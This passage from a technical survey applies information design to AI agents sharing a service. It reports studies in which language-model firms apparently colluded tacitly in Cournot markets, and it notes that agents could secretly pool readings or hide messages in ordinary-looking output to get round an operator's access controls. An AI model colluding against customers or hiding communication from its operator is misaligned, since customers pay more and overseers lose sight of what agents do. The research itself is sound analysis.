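| Take the signal for the state itself | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Expect the other to stay at its normal load | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An agent that thinks the variance is 4 attributes four fifths of its signal to θ and expects its neighbour's signal to be three fifths of its own. Its multiplier k solves k = 4/5 − (1/2)(3/5)k, which gives k = 8/13 and welfare of 0.473. Agents that treat the signal as the state itself use k = 2/3, which gives welfare of 4/9. Full disclosure does at least as well and doesn't require agents to infer the state.

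Overestimating the variance cannot raise k above 2/3, so welfare stays above 4/9. Underestimating it can bring k close to zero, where the agents gain almost nothing from their signals. An operator that is unsure what variance to announce should therefore err on the high side.

The last row, by contrast, shows a weakness of full disclosure. If each of two agents expects the other to stay at its normal load, both choose θ and gain nothing, just like agents whose aims leave out congestion. Under opposite noise, the same expectation does no harm because the correct forecast of the neighbour's load is zero, its normal level. With full disclosure, agents know the state but must predict each other, while with opposite noise they must infer the state instead.

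The opposite-noise signals also protect a careful agent from a careless neighbour, because the two readings are uncorrelated. Each agent earns k(1 − k), which depends only on its own k. Under full disclosure, an agent that chooses 2θ/3 earns 1/9 instead of 2/9 if its neighbour chooses θ. The best signals give uncorrelated readings only at β = −1/2, so they don't provide this protection at other values.

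### Different priors

The earlier result that signals cannot change average loads no longer holds if an agent has a wrong belief about the state's average. The proof relied on each agent's estimates averaging out to the state's true average, which happens only if the agent's prior is right.

Suppose θ averages 1.5 but both agents think it averages 2. If the operator tells them nothing, each chooses two thirds of 2, for a total of 2.67. If the operator publishes θ, the total averages 2. If the agents instead thought θ averaged 1, the total would be 1.33 if the operator said nothing and would average 2 if it published θ. An operator that wants to avoid an overload should therefore publish θ only when the agents overestimate its average.

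Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that a designer can do better than either of these extremes. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project worth 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the value they expect. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so the politician expects a value of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7.

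The politician thinks the bureaucrat is too optimistic, and so expects that revealing the value would lower the bureaucrat's average effort from 1.7 to 1.1. But the politician expects a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5 to raise average effort to 1.8. If the value is not 1.5, the bureaucrat's expectation of it rises to 1.83. The politician thinks this will happen nine times in ten. The bureaucrat thinks it will happen six times in ten, and so expects its own average effort to stay at 1.7. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the action equals the expected state and there are at least three possible states, a designer with smooth preferences over the action can gain from some test for almost every pair of priors.

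To find the best test, the designer needs to know the agent's prior as well as its own. The agent's updated probability for each state is then proportional to

designer's updated probability × (agent's prior / designer's prior)

After the result "not 1.5", for example, the politician puts the probability that the value is 2 at 5.6%, while the bureaucrat puts it at 83%. The formula works for any test if both sides initially think every state is possible and agree on how likely each result is in each state.

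Alonso and Câmara study a single receiver. In a network, an agent's load also depends on what it expects its neighbours to do, so the designer would need to know what each agent thinks the others believe. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a subtler difference in priors, where the receiver knows the distribution of each of two parts of the state but ignores the correlation between them. That mistake could matter when each agent has its own state and the best signals combine those states.

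A designer that knows only a set of priors the agent might hold can assume the least favourable one, as in Kosterina's model. Her example is a drug company that knows only that the regulator puts at least a certain probability on the drug being safe enough.

#### Do language-model agents share a prior?

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give reason to doubt that two agents running on the same language model necessarily share a prior. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. They checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, for example that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one.

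When the models answered each question in a separate chat, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. When they answered all the questions in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but their answers in separate chats did not reflect one consistent set of beliefs.

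The test used only ten scenarios per rule, and the models had to supply their own forecasts. An operator can avoid much of the problem by stating the average and variance of θ in the same message as the signal. An agent with private data on how the service behaves may still disagree with those figures.

#### Learning instead of a common prior

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops the common prior. A principal and an agent interact repeatedly, and both can learn from the history of states. The paper makes no assumption about how the states arise, but it requires the agent to satisfy a version of the no-regret condition, so that the agent does not keep missing gains that are clear from the history.

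For the shared service, this would mean publishing the actual value of θ after each round. The operator would not need to know the agents' initial beliefs, but it would need many rounds and agents that learn from them. An agent that starts each session without a record of earlier rounds cannot learn from those rounds.

Another approach is to ask the agents what they believe. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats an AI agent's beliefs as part of its private type, along with its objective, what it can do, and what it can find out. The designer commits to rules for recommendations, permissions and rewards under which the agent does best by reporting its type truthfully and following its recommendation. A false report can change the permissions and rewards the agent gets later.

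The designer in this framework no longer needs to know each agent's beliefs but must control payments or access, so the method goes beyond information design. Tian's formulas for the best contract also take as given how the agents' private characteristics change over time, so they require knowledge about the agents instead of a shared belief about the state.

### Distorted updating

Even with the right prior, an agent may give the wrong weight to new evidence. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a large class of such agents, those whose belief after any signal is a fixed distortion function of the correct Bayesian belief. A designer that knows this function can solve the problem as before.

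A conservative updater, for example, ends up partway between its prior and the Bayesian posterior. An agent that follows Grether's rule raises its prior and the likelihood of the evidence to chosen powers before multiplying them. It gives too little weight to what it knew beforehand if the power on the prior is below one, and underreacts to news if the power on the likelihood is below one.

If the agents in the running example follow Grether's rule with a power of 1/2 on the evidence, then under opposite noise each attributes a third of its reading to θ, instead of the half that Bayes' rule implies. This gives k = 0.4 and welfare of 0.48. Full disclosure still yields 4/9, because conclusive evidence outweighs any prior.

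Conservative updaters do not fully believe even an exact reading. If they move a fraction w of the way from the prior to the published value, each chooses 2w/3 times that value. With w = 3/4, each chooses the ideal load, θ/2, and full disclosure achieves welfare of 1/2. Their underreaction offsets the harm that each agent's load does to the other. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar effect in a model of a firm and a customer, where a customer biased against the product can end up better off on average.

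#### When recommendations are no longer enough

Distorted updating can also invalidate the first step of the solution method, which replaces signals with recommended actions. That step works for a Bayesian agent because, when one recommendation replaces several signals, the agent's belief is an average of the beliefs those signals would have produced. A distorted belief need not be such an average. De Clippel and Zhang show that recommendations are enough, essentially, only if the distortion maps straight lines between beliefs to straight lines. Conservative updating meets this condition, but many other rules do not.

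In the running example, each agent's recommended load is half of its reading, so the two carry the same information and an operator can send the recommendation instead. An agent that follows the recommendation does not have to make the inference, but one that rechecks it using the wrong variance would still choose a load of 8/13 of its reading.

#### Repeating the news

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that repeating a fact gives a designer extra influence over conservative updaters, because each repeat moves their beliefs further. A Bayesian agent's beliefs would not change on hearing the same fact again.

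Suppose the agents in the running example move half of the remaining distance each time the operator publishes θ. After one announcement, each chooses θ/3 and welfare is 0.44. After two, each chooses θ/2 and welfare is 0.50. A third lowers welfare to 0.49, and further announcements lower it towards 0.44.

An operator could also use repetition to shift the average load. For example, a single agent's load might equal its estimate of θ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the operator announces good news once and bad news many times, the agent's load is 1/2 after good news and close to −1 after bad news. The load averages about −1/4, although the agent's prior was correct. Azrieli and Das prove that a designer whose payoff is linear in beliefs can always gain by sending a sequence of signals to conservative updaters, but could gain nothing with Bayesian agents.

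In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) shows that, for a broad class of updating rules, the timing of signals can be ignored in every problem only if an agent reaches the same belief whether signals arrive together or one at a time. Grether's rule has this property only when the power on the prior is one. With any other power, even an empty message can change the agent's belief. In the prosecutor example, a judge that starts with a 30% belief in guilt and applies a power of 1/2 to its prior moves to about 40% after an empty message, so the prosecutor can gain by sending one first.

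#### When the designer does not know the distortion

All of these results assume that the designer knows the agent's updating rule. De Clippel and Zhang offer two ways to weaken that assumption. The designer can assign probabilities to several possible rules, or it can plan for the worst belief within some distance of the Bayesian one.

Massicot et al. (2022), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, study a setting closer to the games considered here, since both sides have quadratic payoffs. Their designer assumes only that the receiver behaves almost like a Bayesian. They find that the best signals may then not be linear in the state. An operator that wants to guard against small departures from Bayesian behaviour therefore can't assume that the best Gaussian signals are the best overall.

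### How well language models update

Tests on language models have given very different results depending on whether the model could reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues built a task in which a model had to identify a protein from experimental results. They invented the proteins, experiments and probabilities, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model received the prior and the exact probabilities of each result, and had to state its updated beliefs.

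Without reasoning, five open-weight models strayed far from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, three of the models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

A harder version of the task had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, and sometimes invented the results. Once it could run Python code, it matched the ideal Bayesian.

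Working out an estimate from an opposite-noise signal is much simpler than either version of this task, so a reasoning model that knows the variances of θ and ε should manage it. Agents that answer without reasoning, perhaps to save time or money, are more likely to misread such signals.

Other studies link Bayesian updating to model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, showed models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey piece by piece. The larger models' beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule, with a moderate correlation, while the smaller models' beliefs were noisier. The models had to judge the strength of each piece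 of testimony themselves, which is harder than using stated probabilities.

Cheng and colleagues also prompted the models to follow particular rules, including Grether's rule and conservative updating. The large models could follow them approximately, but the small ones could not without further training. Because an owner's prompt can change how an agent updates its beliefs, the operator could not work out which distortion to plan for just from knowing which model the agent runs on.

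Updating may also get worse over a long interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open-weight models in games with hidden information. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read the language models' estimates of hidden facts from their internal activity. Early in a repeated game, these estimates changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half of its initial value, and the models were underreacting to new information. In the running example, underreaction would lower k.

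### Errors in the best response

An agent can form the right beliefs and still choose the wrong action. Economists often model such errors with quantal response, in which an agent usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If λ measures how rational the agent is, the standard version makes the probability of each action proportional to

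exp(λ × expected payoff)

When λ is zero, the agent chooses at random. As λ grows, it approaches exact best response.

In the linear-quadratic game, this kind of error does not change which signals are best. An agent's payoff falls with the square of the distance from its best response, so its load is normally distributed around that response with variance 1/λ. The errors average zero, so each agent's forecast of its neighbour's load stays the same. In the running example, the errors lower welfare by 1/λ whatever signals the agents receive, so the operator can choose the best signals without knowing λ.

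Departures from perfect rationality do more harm when agents face yes-or-no choices. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study one sender who always wants one receiver to act, as when a seller wants a buyer to buy. If the sender's gain from the action is the same in every state, a scheme designed for a perfectly rational receiver can guarantee at least half of the best possible result at any level of rationality. The scheme sends the same message in all the states where the receiver is meant to act and reveals every other state.

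The usual alternative is a recommendation, "act" or "don't act", which also lumps the other states together. It works equally well on a rational receiver but has no such guarantee for a noisy one. A noisy receiver sometimes acts when it should not, and does so more often in some bad states than in others. The sender benefits from these mistakes, and lumping the bad states together can eliminate most of them.

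Feng and colleagues show that when the sender's gain depends on the state and the receiver's rationality is unknown, no scheme can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, even with only two states. The sender then needs at least a rough estimate of how rational the receiver is.

#### From belief to action in language models

Sobotka and colleagues found that the language models they tested often did not best-respond to their own internal estimates. In repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, doing so would have earned more than the models' actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Best-responding to its internal estimates would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

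Part of the problem was that the models preferred certain action labels. Putting the internal estimates into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The prompt for these games allowed only a single-letter answer, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can work through a problem first.

These errors are unlikely to be harmless like those described above. A model biased towards the action labelled "A" makes the same mistake every time, so its errors do not average out. If an agent's load were consistently 0.2 above its best response, its neighbour would have to learn this to respond correctly.

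Models can come much closer to the theory when researchers optimise their prompts. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had one language model persuade another in plain language, in settings such as a courtroom or a recommendation letter. An algorithm searched for the prompts that served each side best, and the results matched those of the classic theory. However, an operator cannot count on its customers to have found such prompts.

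### Why repeated play changes the prediction

The theory so far describes agents that meet once or treat each round as if it were the only one. Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to what the others did before, which can sustain behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single round.

Economists usually study this in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a version in which firm i produces x_i and earns

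b_i x_i − x_i Σ_j x_j

where b_i is the firm's marginal benefit from output and the sum includes its own output. With two firms that have the same b, halving this payoff gives exactly the payoff in the running example, with θ = b/2 and β = −1/2. The only difference is that output cannot be negative.

Suppose both agents know that θ is 1 in every round. In the one-round equilibrium, each chooses 2/3 and earns 0.222. If both cut their loads to 1/2, each earns 0.250. But an agent that expects the other to choose 1/2 would do better by choosing 3/4, which earns 0.281, so an agreement to choose 1/2 would not hold if they played only one round.

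Now suppose each agent plays 1/2 as long as the other does, and returns to 2/3 for good if the other ever stops. An agent that stops first gains 0.031 once and loses 0.028 in every later round. Continuing to play 1/2 is therefore worthwhile, without any communication between the agents, if each values the next round's payoff at least 9/17 (about 53%) as much as this round's. Playing 2/3 in every round is still an equilibrium, so the designer can no longer rely on a single equilibrium.

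If θ varies, an agent that knows the state gains most from breaking the pattern when θ is far from its average. At θ = 2, it gains 0.125, four times as much as at θ = 1. The operator's disclosures can therefore affect whether the agents cooperate.

On the shared service, this cooperation would raise welfare under full disclosure from 4/9 to 1/2, the level the best signals achieve, so the operator would have no reason to add noise. In a product market, the same behaviour is tacit collusion, and the firms gain by producing less while their customers pay more.

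### Language-model firms in Cournot markets

Language models have kept prices above the one-round equilibrium in such markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), models, mainly GPT-4, ran firms that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The models received their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas behind them.

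When two language-model firms played each other, they consistently produced less than in the one-round equilibrium, which kept prices and profits higher. Prices reached as much as twice the equilibrium level, according to the main text. Firms that best-responded to the previous round would have reached equilibrium within a few rounds.

Firms may produce too little because they are colluding or because they don't understand the market. Deshpande and Jacobson give two reasons to doubt that the models misunderstood the market. The same models reached competitive prices against opponents that always played the equilibrium or always best-responded. Their investment decisions, which affected only their own costs, were also much closer to optimal than their output decisions. This evidence suggests collusion, but it does not show that the models were deterring each other with the threat of higher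 output.

This market also matches the theory above only approximately. A given percentage change in output changes the price by the same percentage at every output level, so best responses are not linear. *Institutional AI* (2026) stays closer to the linear-quadratic form. It tests rules meant to stop language-model firms from colluding, using a repeated Cournot market with linear demand, several products and capacity limits.

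In markets with firms of different sizes, Deshpande and Jacobson found that medium and large firms produced less than in equilibrium, while small firms produced about as much or more. Forcing only the few largest firms to best-respond brought prices back to the equilibrium level. An operator that relies on the one-round equilibrium might therefore need to check only its biggest customers.

### Do stronger models play closer to equilibrium?

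*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people or with theory in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In the "beauty contest", where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models came closer to equilibrium than the original human participants. People also moved closer to equilibrium when they knew they were playing against models.

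The review provides little evidence of how large these differences are, because Teo could rarely extract comparable figures from the published abstracts and at least two of the studies had no human participants. One clear comparison comes from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

Teo proposes that models reproduce the textbook solution in well-known games because it was in their training data, while people use shortcuts. The prisoner's dilemma result fits this explanation poorly, because the textbook solution is to defect and the model was further from it than people were.

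Some evidence suggests that better reasoning brings play closer to theory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A 2024 study in Teo's review found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to how people play. This fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that reasoning greatly improves updating.

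Akata and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in those that require coordination, such as the "battle of the sexes". In that game, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. It has more than one equilibrium, so a player cannot work out what the other will choose from the payoffs alone. Repeated Cournot competition also has more than one equilibrium, and a stronger model might settle on the competitive output or discover that producing less is more profitable.

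## When agents learn things the designer did not tell them

The best signals for the shared service work only if each agent sees its own reading and nothing else. Agents that compare readings, run their own tests or watch how busy the service is will know more than the operator told them and choose different loads.

### What a leak does to the two-agent example

In the running example (β = −1/2, θ with variance 1), agent 1 sees θ + ε and agent 2 sees θ − ε. The two readings sum to 2θ, so agents that pool them learn θ exactly. Pooling therefore has the same result as full disclosure, and welfare falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

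Now suppose only agent 2 sees both readings, and agent 1 does not know this, so agent 1 still plays half its reading. Agent 2 knows θ and can predict agent 1's load exactly, so its best response is θ − (θ + ε)/4, which equals 3θ/4 − ε/4. Agent 2's payoff rises from 1/4 to 5/16. Agent 1's payoff falls from 1/4 to 1/8, because agent 2's load now tends to be high when agent 1's load is high.

The table adds two other cases. In one, agent 1 knows about the leak. In the other, each agent secretly reads both dashboards and thinks it is the only one doing so.

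| Who sees both readings | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Agent 2, without agent 1 knowing | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.438 |
| Agent 2, and agent 1 knows | 0.111 | 0.361 | 0.472 |
| Both agents, openly | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Both agents, each in secret | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |

The agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by looking at the other's reading, whether or not the other looks, but both are worse off if both look than if neither does. They would therefore refuse an open exchange of readings, which would lower each agent's payoff by 0.028, but each would still take the other's reading if it could.

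Agent 2 gains even more if agent 1 knows about the leak. Agent 1 then expects agent 2 to respond strongly to θ, so it plays only a third of its reading and leaves agent 2 more of the service. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to announce that it can see both dashboards, unless that would prompt agent 1 to look at both too.

The risk of a leak is only a weak reason to give up private signals here. If agent 2 might secretly see both readings, opposite-noise signals still give higher expected welfare than full disclosure unless the chance of a leak is above 8/9. If both agents might secretly see both readings, the limit is 4/9.

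Targeted disclosure can be more fragile. If the operator tells only agent 1 the value but agent 2 secretly learns it, agent 2 adds a load of θ/2 to agent 1's load of θ, and welfare falls to 0.375.

Under full disclosure, agents have nothing left to learn, so the problem arises only when the designer does best by withholding information. The loss is larger on the earlier ring of four agents with βd = −0.6, where welfare falls from 1.04 to 0.78 if all neighbours pool their readings.

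### Information the agents already have

An agent may also know something before the operator sends any signal. For example, it could time a small test job on the shared service. The operator can add to this knowledge but cannot remove it.

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that the more information agents start with, the smaller the set of outcomes a designer can bring about. Information generally lets agents match their actions to the state more closely, but it also gives them more reasons to reject a recommendation. Only the second effect matters here, because the designer could have supplied any missing information itself.

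It is hard to define "more information" for a group. Bergemann and Morris use a condition called individual sufficiency, which they explain in their later survey. Suppose each agent receives a signal from each of two information structures. The first structure is individually sufficient for the second if we can arrange the signals so that an agent that has its signal from the first learns nothing more from the second about the state or the other agents' signals. If this condition holds, the designer can achieve no more under the first structure than under the second, whatever game the agents play. If it fails, in some game the designer can achieve an outcome under the first structure that is impossible under the second.

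The comparison depends on more than what the agents know jointly. Opposite-noise readings jointly reveal θ, just as full disclosure does. But if the agents have only these readings, the designer can still tell both of them θ, and once both know θ, the designer cannot return them to knowing only the readings.

The theorem covers games with finitely many agents, actions and states, and assumes a common prior. It also makes the strong assumption that the designer can base its recommendations on what the agents already know.

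#### Whether the designer can see what the agents know

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows why this assumption matters with an example of one depositor and one bank. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If the depositor stays, they gain y when the bank is solvent and lose 1 when it is insolvent. If they withdraw, they get zero. A regulator wants the depositor to stay and designs the depositor's information.

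When y = 0.9, one of the plotted values, and the depositor has no other information, the regulator can get the depositor to stay whenever the bank is solvent and 90% of the time when it is insolvent. If the depositor instead has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the regulator knows the signal, the 90% falls to 57%. If the regulator does not know the signal, the best scheme in this example gets the depositor to stay with an insolvent bank only 39% of the time. Asking the depositor about the signal does not help, because the regulator could reach the same outcomes without asking.

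The same distinction appears in the shared service example. Suppose each agent's test job measures θ with an independent error of variance 2, which removes a third of the agent's variance about θ. If the operator cannot see the results and sends the usual opposite-noise signals, welfare is 0.476, which is lower than 0.50 but still better than full disclosure.

If the operator can see both results, it can keep welfare at 0.50 by replacing the noise ε with half the difference between agent 1's result and agent 2's. An agent whose test came out too high then tends to get a reading that is also too high, and once it has the reading, it learns nothing more about θ from its own test. But if each test removes more than a third of the variance, no signals can keep welfare at 0.50.

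#### When the best policy is to add nothing

*Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) works out the linear-quadratic case for a very large population of identical firms. Each firm has an independent signal about demand, and an intermediary such as a trade association can pool these signals and report back to the firms. As in the earlier market with many firms, γ measures how strongly the firms' actions are substitutes, and full disclosure is best if γ is at most 1.

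If γ is above 1, the firms' joint profit is highest when each firm's information removes a share 1/γ of the variance. If their own signals remove less than that, the intermediary should give each firm a separate noisy report that makes up the difference. Otherwise, it should send no report.

For example, if γ is 3 and the firms' own signals already remove half of the variance, disclosing nothing gives 96% of the maximum profit, while full disclosure gives 75%. An operator that ignores what its customers already know might send signals that make them worse off.

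Bergemann and Morris show that more precise initial information also raises the lowest possible correlation between a firm's action and the state θ, and between any two firms' actions. An operator therefore has less scope to make well-informed agents respond less to θ or act less in step with one another.

### Signals that spread from agent to agent

Galperti and Perego (2025), in *Games with information constraints*, study leaks that follow a known pattern. The designer can send signals only to certain agents, called seeds. A spillover network then determines who else sees those signals. If a path of links runs from one agent to another, the second agent sees everything the designer told the first.

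In this setting, an agent must be willing to follow its recommendation even after seeing those of every agent whose signals reach it. Galperti and Perego prove that, when the designer can reach every agent directly, the achievable outcomes are exactly those that meet this stronger obedience condition. The recommendations may have to be instructions to randomise, such as "toss a coin between A and B". In a game where one agent wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid a match, a recommendation to play a definite action would fail once both agents saw it.

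A designer that can reach only the seeds may still be able to inform another agent privately. Suppose the state is 0 or 1, the seeds are agents 1 and 2, and agent 3 sees everything they see. The designer tells agent 1 the result of a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and tells agent 2 whether that number differs from the state. Neither seed learns anything about the state, but agent 3 can work it out from the two messages.

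The same arithmetic is a warning about leaks. An operator that checked each of these data feeds separately would conclude that neither revealed anything.

If agent 1 could also see agent 2's message, it would learn the state too, so the designer could no longer inform agent 3 without informing agent 1. Galperti and Perego show more generally that if every seed whose signals reach one agent also reaches another, the second agent knows whatever the first could know. We can therefore add a link from the first to the second without changing anything. After adding all such links, we can treat every agent as a seed and apply the stronger obedience condition.

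Expanded networks make it possible to compare patterns of spillover. One pattern allows fewer outcomes than another in every game exactly when each agent in its expanded network sees at least the signals that agent sees in the other's. If the designer can already reach everyone, extra links can only reduce what it can do. Otherwise, a new link may help by opening another channel to an agent that is hard to reach.

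#### Designing around a known leak

A leak that the operator knows about may do little harm. Suppose agent 2 sees whatever the operator tells agent 1, but agent 1 doesn't see what the operator tells agent 2. The operator can tell agent 2 the value of θ and tell agent 1 nothing, which still gives welfare of 1/2. If each agent sees what the operator tells the other, the two always have the same information, and the best the operator can do is publish θ.

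On the ring of four with β = −0.3, which agents share their readings with each other matters more than how many leaks there are. The scheme fails if neighbours share their readings, but sharing between agents on opposite sides changes nothing because they already get the same reading.

Leaks can also be useful when someone other than the designer chooses the information. Galperti and Perego describe a manager with two divisions, each of which decides whether to put effort into its own task. The manager does not control what the divisions learn from outside, but can decide whether they must share it. The manager should require full sharing if judging each arrangement by its worst possible outcome, because full sharing allows the fewest outcomes, and should put a firewall between the divisions if judging by the best. In practice, Nintendo separated marketing from game development, while Capital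 One required full transparency between marketing and risk analysis.

This analysis takes the spillover network as given and assumes that every signal travels all the way along each path, without agents deciding what to pass on. Agents with different owners might share selectively or lie, but Galperti and Perego leave strategic communication largely to future work.

### Learning what an agent knows

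An operator that cannot see an agent's other sources of information may be able to infer what the agent learned from them by watching how it acts. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender that faces one receiver with two possible actions. Its example is a marketing platform whose customers also consult a review site. The platform knows each product's quality and sees whether the customer buys, but not the review.

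Suppose a customer buys a product if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. They read a review from a site that is right 80% of the time, but the platform does not know how accurate the site is. Before the customer reads the review, the platform can send messages that move their estimate of the probability that the product is good anywhere from 0 to 1. The customer then buys after a good review if that estimate was at least 0.2, and after a bad review only if it was at least 0.8.

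If the platform slowly raises the probability, the share of good products that customers buy therefore jumps from 0 to 80% at 0.2, then to 100% at 0.8. For bad products, the share jumps from 0 to 20% and then to 100% at the same two points. Where the jumps occur shows how each review changes customers' minds, and their sizes show how often each review appears.

Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for these jumps, estimates the outside signals and then chooses a scheme that allows for errors in the estimates. Its average shortfall over T rounds, compared with the best scheme for a sender who knew the outside source, shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Yorulmaz and Başar's steering algorithm has the same rate. The number of test rounds grows moderately with the number of states and outside signals, but computing the final scheme can take exponential time.

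The sender must already know the prior, the receiver's payoffs and the number of possible outside signals. The outside source must not change, and its errors must be independent of the sender's signals given the state. This independence fails if the outside source is another agent's dashboard showing θ − ε. The method also covers only one receiver, so an operator with many interacting agents could not apply it directly.

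### Learning from what other agents do

An agent's actions can reveal its reading even if agents never exchange readings. In the running example, each agent plays half of its reading, so an agent that sees its neighbour's load can double it to recover the neighbour's reading. If θ stays the same in the next round, both agents then know θ, and welfare drops to 4/9.

Hiding the individual loads does not solve this. The total load under the best signals is exactly θ, so an agent that can tell how busy the service is learns the state. An agent can also work out θ after a single round by measuring how well its own jobs ran. Agent 1's return on each unit of load is θ minus half of agent 2's load, which comes to 3θ/4 + ε/4. Multiplying that return by four and subtracting agent 1's reading gives 2θ.

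Eksin, Molavi and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters*, show how this kind of learning spreads through larger groups. Agents play a repeated game, and each starts with its own noisy measurement of a fixed state. After every round, each agent sees its neighbours' actions and updates its beliefs about the state and about everyone else's measurements. Because best responses are linear and the measurement errors are normally distributed, each action is a weighted sum of the original measurements, and the agents can track their beliefs with a standard recursive filter.

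Eksin and colleagues simulated competing firms that each affected all the others but saw only their neighbours' output. They placed five firms on a line, five on a star and ten on a ring. In all three networks, every firm reached the output it would have chosen if it had known every firm's measurements. This took about as many rounds as the network's diameter, the number of links between the two firms farthest apart, which is four for the line, two for the star and five for the ring. The outer firms on the star did not learn one another's measurements, but they learned the average, which was all they needed to choose that output.

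A scheme designed for a single round can therefore become less effective quickly when it is repeated. How quickly depends on how fast the state changes. If θ is redrawn independently each round, agents learn nothing about its current value from past loads, and the operator can use the same scheme indefinitely. If the correlation between one round's θ and the next is 0.9, knowing last round's value removes 81% of the variance. Opposite noise can then help only with the remaining 19%, so its advantage over full disclosure shrinks from 0.056 to 0.011.

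Each simulated agent knows the whole network and the accuracy of everyone's measurement, and simulates the entire group to interpret what it sees. Language-model agents may learn more slowly than these agents on a large network. But the two-agent calculation takes only a line of arithmetic, and an agent with a log of past readings and results could find the relationship by fitting a line to them.

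Eksin and colleagues also assume that agents consider only the current round. An agent that looked further ahead might change its load to hide what it knows, or give up some payoff now to learn more. Neither behaviour would restore the operator's original scheme.

### How information gets around in real systems

Operators can close some of these routes with access controls, which limit the data, tools and channels an agent can use. The table shows how these controls apply to the shared service.

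| Route | How an agent could learn more | Can access controls close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and tools | Both agents save notes in one folder, or a tool gives one agent results stored for the other | Yes, if the operator runs the files and tools |
| Messages | The agents compare readings in a chat channel | Only on channels the operator controls |
| A common owner | One company runs both agents and combines their logs | No |
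| Web search | The hardware supplier's public status page reports a fault | Only if the operator controls the agent's internet access |
| Prices and response times | The agent sees how much its jobs cost or how long they take | No, because it needs these to use the service |
| Knowledge in the model | The model already knows how this type of hardware usually performs | No |

Separate storage and permissions help most against the one-sided leak, where one agent reads the other's dashboard without the other knowing. They help less when the agents belong to outside owners, because an owner can connect its agent to data and channels that the operator never sees. If one company owns both agents, treating them as a single agent with two loads may be more realistic.

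Market data is especially hard to withhold. In Deshpande and Jacobson's two-firm Cournot markets, for example, either firm could work out the other's output by subtracting its own from the total. An operator could delay or round such figures, but an agent would still learn something from its own results.

Agents that run on the same model may start with similar knowledge of the hardware from that model, so they may make similar errors. Shared errors make the agents' loads move together, which opposite noise is meant to prevent.

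Agents that want to share information despite the controls may also be able to hide messages in ordinary-looking output.

An operator can plan for the routes it cannot close by treating them as known links in a spillover network. If the agents are likely to learn θ from their own results within a round or two, private signals are worth using only when the state changes quickly. Otherwise, publishing θ gives nearly the same welfare and requires no secrecy.

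## Whether the designer can be believed and trusted

All the schemes so far work only if agents believe the operator's announced rule. In the running example (two agents, β = −1/2), an agent that ignores its signal stays at its normal load. If both do this, welfare is zero, however well the operator chose the signals.

The operator's influence may be undesirable even if agents believe what it tells them. An operator can always keep its word and still pursue an aim that harms its customers or the public.

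### Why an operator might misreport

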